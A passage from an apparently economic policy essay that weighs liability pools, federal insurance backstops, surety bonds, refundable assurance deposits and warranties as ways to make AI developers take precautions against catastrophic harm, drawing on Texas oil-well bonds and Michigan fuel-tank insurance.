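The obvious objection to shared liability is moral hazard, since a developer that can pass part of its bill to competitors has less reason to avoid an accident. If five developers with $50bn each shared every loss equally, one that caused $50bn of harm would pay only $10bn, while ordinary liability would take all $50bn. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it loses as much as it would under ordinary liability.

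Friedman also considers asking a failing company's rivals to pay earlier if the company is close to a safety breakthrough or its assets might go to someone more reckless. The company would have to repay them over time. This exception looks risky, since almost any large developer could claim its survival is good for safety.

Friedman also replies that fear of a careless competitor gives companies a reason to watch one another. They could agree on outside audits, share safety tools or set up their own mutual insurer, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. The nuclear industry's record before 1979 is evidence that this doesn't happen automatically. But if there were five AI developers, each would have far more at stake in a rival's accident than one nuclear operator among dozens does.

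If the example developer and four others like it pooled everything they own, the yearly incentive would change as follows:

| | Developer alone | Five developers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Money available for $500bn of harm | $50bn | $250bn |
| Share of the harm covered | 10% | 50% |
| Saved by the developer if it takes the precaution | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |
| Saved by the other four | $0 | $1bn |
| Total saving | $0.25bn | $1.25bn |
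| Cost of the precaution | $2bn | $2bn |

The other four developers would gain $1bn a year from the developer's precaution, so they would have good reason to press for it or help pay for it. But the precaution costs $2bn and would save all five together only $1.25bn, so they would agree to skip it even if they could monitor one another perfectly and bargain without friction. The pool would need $400bn, or eight such developers, for the precaution to break even.

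Pooling works much better for safety research that everyone can use. Suppose the same $2bn a year paid for a tool that halved the risk at all five companies. Without pooling, the companies would save $0.25bn each, or $1.25bn in total, which is less than the tool costs. With pooling, each would save about $1.25bn because the risk from the other four would fall too, so any two could split the cost and still save money. This supports Friedman's claim that developers would want to create and share such tools.

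Pooling would also raise each developer's expected payment from $0.5bn to about $2.5bn a year, because a disaster caused by any of the five could cost it everything. About $2bn of that would depend on its rivals' behaviour. Friedman would charge riskier companies a larger share, using a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to check, but they mostly measure size, so two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if only one had taken the precaution.

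Congress limited each nuclear operator's payment and spread it over years, which helps operators stay in business after someone else's accident. But sharing the cost of a $500bn AI catastrophe would bankrupt all five developers in the pool, including four that had done nothing wrong. A government that depended on their systems might well excuse them from paying. If the developers expected this, they would have less reason to watch one another.

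### A federal layer above the industry

In 2026 Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress prepare an AI version of every Price-Anderson layer. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500m, an industry pool would supply an amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would back both. The amounts come from a July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers.

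Allen prefers this to the government's terrorism insurance programme, which the same report says works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. He wants industry money to come first so that developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing losses. He also wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies it. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, a dispute worth about $1.4bn.

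The government would collect data on AI incidents before deciding the details. Allen argues that if private insurers proved able to cover AI, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This counts only money actually spent. With $500m of private cover and a $30bn pool, taxpayers would be liable for about $470bn of the example developer's possible harm. The expected loss on that liability is $4.7bn a year, even in years when nothing happens.

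The effect on developers' care would depend on whether Congress also copied the cap on liability. If it did, and five developers shared the $30bn equally, the example developer would owe about $6.5bn after its own catastrophe, including the first $500m. The precaution would then save it only about $33m a year, compared with $250m under ordinary liability. Congress could avoid this by keeping each developer liable up to the full value of its assets and using federal money only for the remaining damage. It could also charge developers for the guarantee, as Trout proposed in 2024.

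## Texas oil-well bonds and fuel-tank insurance in Michigan

Two American rules for more ordinary hazards give a clearer test than nuclear power of whether compulsory insurance or bonds make firms safer. Michigan made owners of underground fuel tanks buy private insurance in 1995, and Texas made every oil and gas producer post a bond from 2002. Economists compared the affected firms with similar firms that the rules had not reached, and found that fuel leaks became less common in Michigan and producers abandoned fewer wells in Texas. Their two studies are the best measured evidence that demanding money in advance changes how firms behave.

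### How a surety bond works

A surety bond involves three parties. A firm has a duty, such as sealing an oil well at the end of its life. A government agency wants to be sure that somebody will pay if the firm doesn't do it. An insurer or bank, called the surety, promises to pay the agency up to a fixed amount in that case. The firm pays the surety a yearly fee, and the surety can recover from the firm any money it pays the agency.

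Because of that right of recovery, a surety's fee is more like a bank's charge for guaranteeing a loan than an insurance premium. An insurer expects to pay some claims and collects enough from all its customers to cover them. A surety expects the firm to do the work or pay the money back, so it loses money only if the firm can do neither. A firm that can repay has as much to lose with the bond as without it, so there is less moral hazard than under insurance. The surety's main risk is a firm that is both careless and poor, so it checks finances and safety records before it signs.

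Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, models how a surety would set its fee. Let v be the damage, y the assets the firm can lose, and β the size of the bond. If the surety takes no collateral, the fee is

average of min(max(v − y, 0), β) + the surety's running costs.

The surety loses whatever part of the damage the firm's assets don't cover, up to the size of the bond. Suppose a firm has $10,000 and a $25,000 bond. If cleanup costs $20,000, the surety loses $10,000. If it costs $1m, the surety loses $25,000 and the public bears $965,000. The fee therefore falls when a firm is richer or more careful, but the surety has no reason to care about damage beyond the bond plus the firm's assets (β + y).

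### The Texas rule

A producer is supposed to plug a dead well with cement to keep oil and salt water out of groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so a small firm may prefer to close down and leave behind an orphan well, which is a well with no responsible owner. From 1990 to 2001, the smallest Texas producers, who together pumped 20% of the oil and gas, left nearly all the orphan wells and committed 95% of the rule violations. In 2001 and 2002, the state collected only a third of the fines it imposed. The most common reason was that the company had gone out of business with no assets, which is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described in theory.

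Texas introduced oil-well bonds in 1991, but a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. A law passed in June 2001 ended that option. Producers then needed either a bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. Nearly all of them bought a surety bond instead of depositing their own cash.

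The surety's annual fee was usually 1% to 2.5% of the bond, but it could exceed 10% to 15% for a firm with weak finances or a bad record. An operator with five wells and a $25,000 bond would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The surety might also demand collateral from the riskier firm.

Each producer had to comply when it first renewed its yearly licence after the rule took effect in March 2002. A producer that renewed in February could operate for another year without a bond, while one that renewed in March needed a bond at once. The renewal date is the anniversary of the firm's first filing, so it doesn't depend on how safe or rich the firm is. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the rule from that of oil prices and other influences on the whole industry.

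### Who left and who changed

About 6% of producers left the industry because of the rule, in addition to the roughly 9% that would have left that year anyway. Other versions of the calculation in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* give figures between 4.5% and 6.6%. Departures jumped when the rule took effect, stayed high during the 12-month rollout and then fell back. The partial rule of 1991 had produced the same pattern.

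Nearly all the effects were among smaller firms:

| | Smaller producers | Largest producers |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving, year before the rule and first year of the rule | 16.5%, then 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0%, then 7.1% (largest fifth) |
| Output of firms that stayed | Down about 5% (smallest four-fifths) | No clear change (largest fifth) |
| Orphan wells per lease among departing firms, before and after | 0.089, then 0.029 (smallest four-fifths) | 0.017, then 0.010, within the margin of error (largest fifth) |
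| Violations of water-protection rules | Clear fall | No clear change |

After the rule, the number of orphan wells left by departing firms of all sizes fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations per lease fell by about 23% across the industry. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers accounted for the drop.

The firms that left had been riskier than those that stayed. They had committed 42% more water-protection violations per well, and 22% of them faced plugging costs of more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with under 10% of the others. Other operators acquired 88% of their leases. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, so Texas's oil output fell little.

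Some careful small firms may have left the industry too. One Texas newspaper warned that the rule could ruin thousands of "honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators". Boomhower thinks few careful firms left, because many insurers competed for the business and only a small share of firms received very high quotes.

Most of the improvement came from firms changing their conduct rather than from the removal of bad firms. In the 2015 version of the study, violations per well fell by 19% across all firms and by 16% among those that stayed in business throughout. The fall in output among small firms also fits the theory, because a firm that has to pay for more of the risk from each well has less reason to keep marginal wells running.

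The evidence on departures and output is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Boomhower could track departures and output month by month as the rule reached each firm. Violations are too rare for that, so the study compares the years before and after the law, and anything else that changed in Texas in 2001 could have contributed to the fall in violations. Boomhower looked for other new regulations that might explain the fall and found none. Well blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure, also fell, by at least 44%, while neighbouring Louisiana had no similar sudden drop. But blowouts fell in the middle of 2001, months before anybody needed a bond. Firms may have been improving their records to get a lower fee, or the timing may have been partly chance.

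### Small bonds and wells that change hands

The Texas bonds were tiny compared with the cost of a bad blowout, which can run to tens of millions of dollars. They worked anyway, probably because their main purpose was to make sure operators plugged their wells, which is much cheaper. In 2001 the state estimated that plugging cost $2 per foot, the same as the bond rate. Plugging five wells of average depth would have cost $33,000, and the operator's $25,000 bond would have covered most of that. Plugging 99 such wells would have cost about $650,000, but the operator's bond would have been only $50,000. So the bond came close to the cost of plugging only for the smallest producers, whose conduct also changed most.

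Elsewhere, bonds fall far short of plugging costs. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. The minimum bonds on federal land were set in 1960 and, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), applied through 2023. In a typical case that the economist Sarah Armitage describes in Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, plugging a well costs $50,000 and the bond is $5,000 to $10,000. A company that plans to close anyway can save at least $40,000 by forfeiting the bond and leaving the well unplugged.

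Larger companies can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it first. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operator in a typical year, even excluding large corporate mergers and internal reorganisations. Wells with little future revenue changed operator more often, and they tended to go to companies smaller than the seller.

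NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) found that, five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells. Wells that went from a large firm to a small one were roughly 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells a large firm had kept.

The industry's innocent explanation for these sales is that small operators may have lower running costs, so they can keep an old well profitable when a large company cannot. The data partly support this, since wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production, although they did not produce more oil or gas overall. But lower running costs don't explain why buyers left dead wells unplugged. Armitage and colleagues accounted for each well's age, depth, location and past output. Companies still choose which wells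 to sell, however, and Armitage says the study cannot fully isolate the effect of the sale.

The Texas rule had moved wells in the opposite direction, from weak firms to stronger ones. Requiring a larger bond when a well is sold could therefore plausibly discourage companies from selling wells just to avoid the cost of plugging them, and several states are considering such a requirement. Armitage points out that small firms pay more for bonds, and if that is only because sureties know little about them, the requirement would also block useful sales. If small firms pay more because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the higher price serves the requirement's purpose.

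### Michigan closes its fund

Texas went from having few bonds to requiring them everywhere, so the effect of having cover cannot be separated from the effect of how sureties priced it. In Michigan, fuel-tank owners had cover both before and after the change, so the effect of pricing can be measured separately.

Most underground fuel tanks belong to petrol stations. Older tanks are bare steel, which rusts, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners to show that they could pay for leaks, either through private insurance of at least $1m per incident or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, paid for mainly by a fuel tax. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel.

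By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared reported leaks in the three states before and after that year:

| Leaks a year per 100 sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
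|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. The comparison assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. On that assumption, private insurance caused Michigan's extra fall of 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, which is 23% of its original rate. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so private insurance prevented roughly 400 leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so this saved about $400m over the eight years, not counting any avoided harm to health.

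The size of the saving depends on that assumption. Michigan started with a higher rate, so it had further to fall. If its rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 without the switch. Private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved about $245m. Even under this assumption, Michigan had 27% fewer leaks than it would have had under the old fund.

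### Why leaks fell

Private insurers charged according to the tank. These were the yearly premiums per tank at one large insurer, Zurich, in 2004:

| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 11–15 years | $500–700 | $320–356 |
| 21–25 years | $1,100–1,380 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that Zurich also added 10% if a site lacked advanced leak detection and 10% to 20% for a previous leak. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover unprotected steel tanks from 1975 at any price.

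A station that replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would cut its premium from $1,380 to $284 per tank, saving about $3,300 a year. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year earlier than planned costs the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest on a $100,000 project. An owner with private insurance would therefore come out ahead by replacing them now, while one covered by the state fund would save nothing by acting early and would do better to wait. For owners buying a new tank, the lower premiums on a double-walled one were worth about $5,300 over 30 years, and the tank cost at most $3,000 more than a single-walled one.

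Owners responded to these prices as expected. About half of Michigan's improvement relative to Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, where the number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that closed. The ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois.

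Stations might also have hidden more leaks once a claim could raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day and buyers routinely tested the soil before taking over a site. A more serious concern is that owners who knew the fund was closing may have hurried to report old leaks while it would still pay, which would have raised the earlier figure. But Michigan's rate was above that of Illinois in every year from 1990 to 1995, so a last-minute rush cannot explain the whole gap. The evidence still comes from only one state and not from a randomised trial. Nine other states closed their funds between 1996 and 2007, and Yin and colleagues suggest studying them to see whether the result holds.

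Michigan's old fund covered tank owners' losses without charging them according to their risk, and the state paid for more leaks as a result. Administrators of such funds could in principle have refused to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but William Foskett, an EPA official, told the researchers that they often paid anyway, because legislators saw payment as an entitlement and refusing would have left the pollution in the ground. A federal fund for AI accidents, such as the one Allen proposed, would come under the same pressure after a disaster.

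### What AI developers have in common with petrol stations

Insurers in Michigan could set useful prices because they understood the hazard. Engineers knew how quickly steel rusts and how to stop it. Some AI accidents also have well-understood causes, such as a stolen password or an agent with more access than it needs. But nobody has comparable knowledge of what would lead an AI system to cause $500bn of harm.

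The large number of cases also helped. Texas had more than 5,000 producers, and Michigan had roughly 1,600 leaks a year before the switch, enough for insurers to correct their prices and for researchers to detect a fall of a quarter. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and none has caused a catastrophe. But many businesses use AI, and their smaller accidents could give insurers a similar record. For those accidents, the Michigan result is a good reason to expect that tying premiums to precautions would reduce harm.

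An insurer can learn a fuel tank's age and material from a form and send someone to confirm them. It could also check whether an AI developer restricts access to its models, keeps logs or has carried out a required test. It would find it much harder to check whether a model that passed the test will behave well after release. An insurer that bases premiums on the precautions it can check will reward those precautions even if others matter more.

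The last difference is the size of the damage. Tank owners had to buy $1m of cover, eight times the average cost of a leak, so the premium reflected nearly all the damage from an ordinary leak. Trout thinks insurers would provide at most $20bn of cover for one AI company, which is only 4% of the harm the example developer might cause.

### A surety bond for a precaution

The Texas bonds suggest a way around the problem of size, because they mainly secured a task rather than the harm that might follow from neglecting it. Suppose a regulator required the example developer to take its $2bn precaution every year and to back that duty with a $2bn surety bond. If the developer skipped the precaution, the surety would pay the regulator $2bn and recover it from the developer, which has $50bn. Skipping the precaution would save the developer nothing and add $0.25bn a year to its expected liability,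 so it would take the precaution.

At the usual Texas rate of 1% to 2.5%, the $2bn bond would cost $20m to $50m a year. If the developer were instead liable for the harm itself, it would need at least $400bn at stake to make the same choice. The bond can be 200 times smaller because it only has to match the cost of the task.

The drawback is that the regulator must know which precaution to require and be able to tell whether the developer has taken it. Liability was attractive because it left that choice to the firm. A developer with $50bn could pay a $2bn fine without a bond, so the bond would mainly add quicker payment and a second inspector. Bonds would be more useful for start-ups that could not pay such a fine, and for duties that outlast a company, such as keeping a dangerous model secure after its owner goes bankrupt.

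### Passing a model to a weaker firm

AI developers could also copy the oil companies that sell old wells. Suppose the example developer moved its riskiest work into a separate company with $1bn of assets, and courts could not reach the parent. The expected payment for the $500bn catastrophe would fall from $500m a year to $10m, and the $2bn precaution would save only $5m. Boomhower lists other ways that firms in hazardous industries can limit what they pay for accidents, including hiring small contractors for dangerous work, closing a company before claims arrive and borrowing from lenders who are repaid ahead of accident victims.

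An AI model is easier to pass on than an oil well. The seller of a well gives up the remaining oil, but a developer can license a copy of its model to a start-up with little money and keep using the original. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Thousands of people may then run the model, and few of them could pay for a serious accident or post a bond.

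A regulator could keep the original developer liable for what its model does when others use it, or require anyone who takes over a dangerous model to post a bond as large as the developer's. The second rule would have the same drawback as requiring a bond on the sale of old wells, because a careful start-up with little money might be unable to get one. Keeping developers liable avoids that problem and gives them a reason to check their customers, but they cannot easily check people who download published weights.

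## Refundable deposits against the worst case

The Texas oil-well bonds worked because everyone knew what task they secured and roughly what it would cost. With a new technology, people may not know what could go wrong, let alone how to prevent it. For such cases, *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed the assurance bond, a refundable deposit against the worst plausible damage.

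### How the deposit works

Under the proposal, a firm would pay directly for any environmental damage it was known to cause. It would also make a deposit into an interest-bearing escrow account, equal to the best current estimate of the largest possible future damage. To recover the deposit and part of the interest, the firm would have to prove that the suspected damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage did happen, the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

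Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide that might, at worst, do $100m of damage to drinking water. It deposits $100m and starts selling. Three years of tests then show that the chemical breaks down in soil and could do no more than $30m of damage, so the company gets $70m back. Without the tests, the whole $100m would stay in the account. Regulators often have to show that a product is harmful before they can restrict it, which gives a company little reason to investigate the risks. The deposit moves the burden of proof to the company and gives it a financial reason to investigate.

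Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, distinguish risk, where the probability is known, from true uncertainty, where it is not. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many of them, but nobody knows how likely a new chemical is to make the neighbours of a waste dump ill. A regulator cannot calculate an expected loss without a probability, though scientists may still describe the worst case. Costanza and Cornwell suggest deposits for toxic chemicals, property development and carbon dioxide emissions, alongside existing regulation.

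### From bottle deposits to paid research

The simplest example is the deposit on a glass bottle. In the early 1970s the economists Edwin Mills and Robert Solow separately proposed a similar charge on other materials, equal to the cost of disposing of them in the most harmful way. They meant it for cases where regulators already knew the effects of each disposal method.

By 1989 Costanza's co-author had adapted the idea to activities with no history. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities Involving Uncertain Future*, starts from the problem that a firm has little reason to look for harm that would fall on other people. The result can be a surprise like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Perrings would set the deposit, W, at

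W = G(E + C).

E is the expected loss from the parts of the activity with a long enough record. C is the largest loss that anyone can reasonably conjecture from the other parts. G is a function that rises with the total. The regulator would recalculate W regularly as research replaced conjecture with knowledge.

Apart from anything the firm forfeits, a deposit of W costs it W(r − d) a year, where r is the market rate of return and d is the interest on the deposit. If r is 8% and d is 5%, the pesticide company's $100m deposit costs it $3m a year. Getting $70m back saves $2.1m a year, which can pay for a good deal of testing. The firm would keep spending on research until further work cost more than it saved.

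Perrings accepts that some research would come too late. If a project's effects would appear only long after it had ended, the firm might learn nothing in time, and a fixed deposit might be reasonable. A firm could also cause damage that nobody had imagined when the regulator set the amount.

### Testing the deposit in a computer game

*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) tested the proposal with a game in which each player ran a firm for 60 simulated years. The 36 players included staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency and students and scientists in Maryland and Stockholm. They played 101 games, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. The instructions told them to maximise profit and suggested they might also consider limiting environmental damage.

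At first the firm paid for damage after it happened, and a random factor determined how much of the bill it avoided. The rules changed between years 20 and 40. The firm then paid a deposit for the worst case and received yearly refunds for polluting less than that. Payments for damage came out of the deposit.

The score was total profit divided by total waste. With no player, the simulated firm averaged 9.7 with the deposit and 4.6 without it, so Cornwell and Costanza subtracted those averages from the players' scores. They report that, on the adjusted scores, players produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the deposit. The subtraction enlarges that ratio. The paper's fitted lines imply unadjusted scores of roughly 19 with the deposit and 7 without, a ratio of just under three.

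Practice may explain part of the remaining gap, because the deposit always came second and players' scores rose as they played more games. The game also paused when the rules changed, which gave players time to rethink. Cornwell and Costanza, who call their results preliminary, had expected the deposit to help most when payments for damage were most uncertain. They found no clear sign that it did, perhaps because players never learned how uncertain the payments were.

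The game also left out the hardest parts of the proposal. The estimate of the worst case never changed, so players could not do research to shrink the deposit, and the experiment did not test whether firms would investigate unknown dangers. The firm started with 5,000 units of money and the deposit was only 1,400, so the experiment also did not test whether firms could afford a deposit large enough to cover those dangers. It is modest evidence that people respond to refunds.

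### Kysar's case for nanotechnology

Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, proposed assurance bonds for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology uses particles so small that they behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, which makes them useful but also makes their effects hard to predict. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are as strong as steel but light and flexible, and regulators worried that they might be toxic in the way asbestos is.

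Kysar argues that the two usual ways of regulating such a technology err in opposite directions. Cost-benefit analysis assumes regulators can predict how nature will respond, so it tends to allow products that turn out to be harmful. A strict precautionary rule blocks products until someone shows they are safe, so it tends to keep out some that would have been harmless or beneficial. A deposit lets the firm go ahead but makes it bear the cost of uncertainty. Kysar calls this "symmetric humility", meaning equal modesty about predicting ecosystems and markets.

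A pollution tax would be harder to set, because firms do not get the money back if the estimate of harm proves too high. Some economists would set the deposit below the worst case, since lawsuits and damage to a firm's reputation already encourage care. Kysar replies that nobody can calculate the right amount while the harm is unknown, and that a high starting deposit gives firms a reason to find out. This argument is persuasive when a few years of tests can settle the question, but otherwise the firm keeps paying for uncertainty it cannot reduce.

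In *Using environmental bonds to regulate the risks of GM crops*, Mooney and Gerard (2003) reached a similar but more guarded view of bonds for genetically modified crops. They found that bonds would give some protection against bankruptcy and could encourage earlier research, but would probably cost more to administer than liability alone.

### Raising the money and getting it back

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies three limits: shortage of cash, moral hazard and legal restrictions. It draws on economists' studies of bonds that workers post as a guarantee against shirking.

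Costanza and Cornwell are not very worried about tying up a firm's cash, because they expect a deposit to earn, on average, nearly as much interest as the firm could have earned elsewhere. They also think that a small firm unable to cover the damage it might do should not pass that risk to the public. Kysar adds that a firm could borrow against its deposit or pay a surety to guarantee the amount.

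Experience with smaller guarantees partly supports refundable deposits. The United States made shipowners prove that they could pay for oil spills. According to Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), a worst-case forecast put the cost at $450m a year, but premiums came to $70m in 1996, two years after the programme began. Boyd found that environmental bonds typically cost 1% to 3% of their face value a year. He also argues that much of what firms pay is not a new cost to society, because the public was already bearing the damage.

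However, small and mid-sized coal companies ran short of cash in the 1980s, when sureties became stricter and demanded large amounts of collateral. These programmes also covered familiar hazards and limited sums, while the worst case for a new technology may cost more than the firm owns.

Once a firm has paid, it must trust the regulator to return the money. An employer who holds a worker's bond could falsely accuse the worker of shirking to keep it, and a regulator might be similarly tempted if forfeited deposits went into its own budget. Costanza and Cornwell want a court-like body to settle disputes over refunds, and suggest that an independent agency might hold the deposits. Reserving forfeited money for repairs and victims would remove much of the temptation.

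In practice, regulators have more often asked for too little. Kysar cites the Summitville mine in Colorado, which had a bond of about $5m when its owners went bankrupt and left more than $150m of cleanup. A 1986 government study of 556 mining operations on federal land found that only one had been required to post a bond. In Indonesia, loggers commonly gave up their deposits because replanting the forest cost far more.

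People will also disagree about the worst case. Kysar describes a US rule that told agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them, but not if they were pure conjecture. Observers thought the rule discouraged agencies from examining extreme possibilities. That line would be harder to draw for AI, because experts disagree about whether an AI system could cause human extinction. A court-like body could settle on a worst-case figure, but it would depend heavily on the members' judgment.

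### What the example developer would have to deposit

Suppose that tying up money costs the example developer 3% a year, on top of the chance of losing it. The table compares liability alone with a deposit of everything the developer owns and a deposit of the full $500bn of possible harm:

| | Liability alone | $50bn deposit | $500bn deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that victims could collect | $50bn | $50bn | $500bn |
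| Yearly cost of tying up the money | $0 | $1.5bn | $15bn |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $0.25bn | $0.25bn | $2.5bn |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |

The $500bn deposit makes the precaution worth taking, because the precaution then cuts the developer's expected loss from $5bn to $2.5bn a year and saves more than it costs. But the developer also pays $15bn a year to tie up the money, a cost that Costanza and Cornwell consider minimal. That is three times the expected loss to society without the precaution, and it makes up most of the developer's total cost of $19.5bn a year. The developer would have to close unless its work earned more than that total, even if the work was worth far more than $5bn to everyone else.

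The developer would also have to raise $450bn from other people. If it borrowed the money, the lenders would lose it in a catastrophe. The precaution would then be worth taking only if the lenders charged less interest once the developer had taken it, which is the same problem AI catastrophe bonds have.

The developer could afford a $50bn deposit, and would then have a reason to look for evidence that would earn it a refund. But like a compulsory trust fund, the deposit only sets aside money that courts could already seize, so the precaution would still save the developer $0.25bn a year. Even if the developer raised another $50bn for the deposit and kept its existing assets, the precaution would save it only $0.5bn a year.

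The refund rule also rewards limiting damage more than preventing accidents. The precaution halves the chance of the catastrophe but leaves the worst case at $500bn, so it earns no refund. Suppose another measure limited the damage to $300bn and left the chance at 1%. Society's expected loss would fall by $2bn a year, less than with the precaution. But the developer would save $8bn a year, because it would also get $200bn of its deposit back. It would therefore put far more effort into limiting damage than into preventing accidents.

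Perrings's formula has the opposite weakness. Suppose that W equals E + C and that research proves the $500bn harm has exactly a 1% chance of happening. The harm then counts as a known expected loss, so the deposit falls from $500bn to $5bn, and the developer again has far too little at stake. The rule that Costanza and Perrings proposed in 1990 is safer for AI, because it returns the money only on proof that the damage has not happened or will not happen.

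### Refunds for a model that cannot be recalled

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can get its deposit back by shutting the model down and deleting the weights. If auditors confirm the deletion and that no copies exist elsewhere, the model can do no new harm. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer get a refund this way, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

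Time without an accident would be weak evidence that a deposit should be refunded, as it would be for a bond's rating. A published model with a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 95% if the yearly risk were 0.5%.

Tests would be more useful if the testers tried hard to make the model dangerous, for example by retraining it to remove its safeguards and connecting it to powerful tools. If the model still could not help with a serious attack, its developer might deserve a partial refund. But people may later find ways to make the same weights more capable, so the regulator should keep some of the deposit.

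Better defences could justify a larger refund. If the main danger was that a model could exploit flaws in widely used software, the worst case would shrink once most users had installed fixes. A developer might also argue that its old model adds no danger because newer published models can do the same harm. The regulator should be wary of that argument, because accepting it would let every developer recover its deposit by waiting for a rival to publish a more capable model.

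Smith's *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* describes a bond that a firm forfeits if its activity leads to a specified bad outcome within a set period, whether or not the firm was at fault. That period has no natural end for published model weights, because they cannot be recalled. Holding a $50bn deposit for 20 years would cost $30bn at 3% a year. A developer that kept its weights private could end that cost by retiring the model, so a long deposit would make developers pay for releasing a model irreversibly. Someone would still have to show that the published model, not another one, had contributed to the harm.

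### When the deposit cannot repair the harm

Some catastrophes do irreversible harm but leave many survivors. After an engineered pandemic, a forfeited deposit can support the families of the dead and pay for medical care. The developer's owners would still lose the money, so the threat of forfeiture would encourage them to be careful.

If nobody survived, losing the deposit would matter as little to the developer's owners as losing an AI catastrophe bond would to investors, so the $2.5bn yearly saving in the table would disappear. The deposit would affect the developer only through the cost of tying up the money beforehand and the prospect of a refund. The developer would save the full $15bn a year if it could prove such a catastrophe impossible, but nothing if it only halved the chance. To reward halving the chance, the regulator would have to base the deposit on the probability of the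 harm as well as its size, which would require the estimate that the deposit was meant to avoid.

Kysar's compromise of letting a firm go ahead with money set aside is also less attractive here. It makes sense if the money can repair most of what might go wrong. Where the money can repair nothing, there is a stronger case for the strict precautionary rule, which would require the developer to show that the activity was safe before starting it.

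## Warranties and insurance on AI products

Some insurers back a seller's guarantee that an AI model will perform to a stated standard, and others cover losses when an AI product fails. Both kinds of contract give the insurer a financial reason to examine a product before it does damage. They exist because customers want them, but they cover smaller sums than a deposit against the worst case, which only a regulator could make developers post.

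### How a warranty signals quality

A warranty compensates buyers and can also show which products are good, because honoring it costs the maker of a bad product more than the maker of a good one.

Suppose two companies sell AI systems that process invoices. One system has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and the other a 10% chance, but buyers can't tell them apart. Either company can promise to pay $1m after a failure. Buyers will pay $50,000 a year more for a system with that promise, because they assume only a reliable system would come with one.

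| Yearly figures | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure | 1% | 10% |
| Extra revenue from the warranty | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected payments to buyers | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain or loss from offering it | $40,000 gain | $50,000 loss |

The first company offers the warranty and the second doesn't, so the buyers' assumption is correct. The second company also has a reason to fix its system, since it could then charge the higher price.

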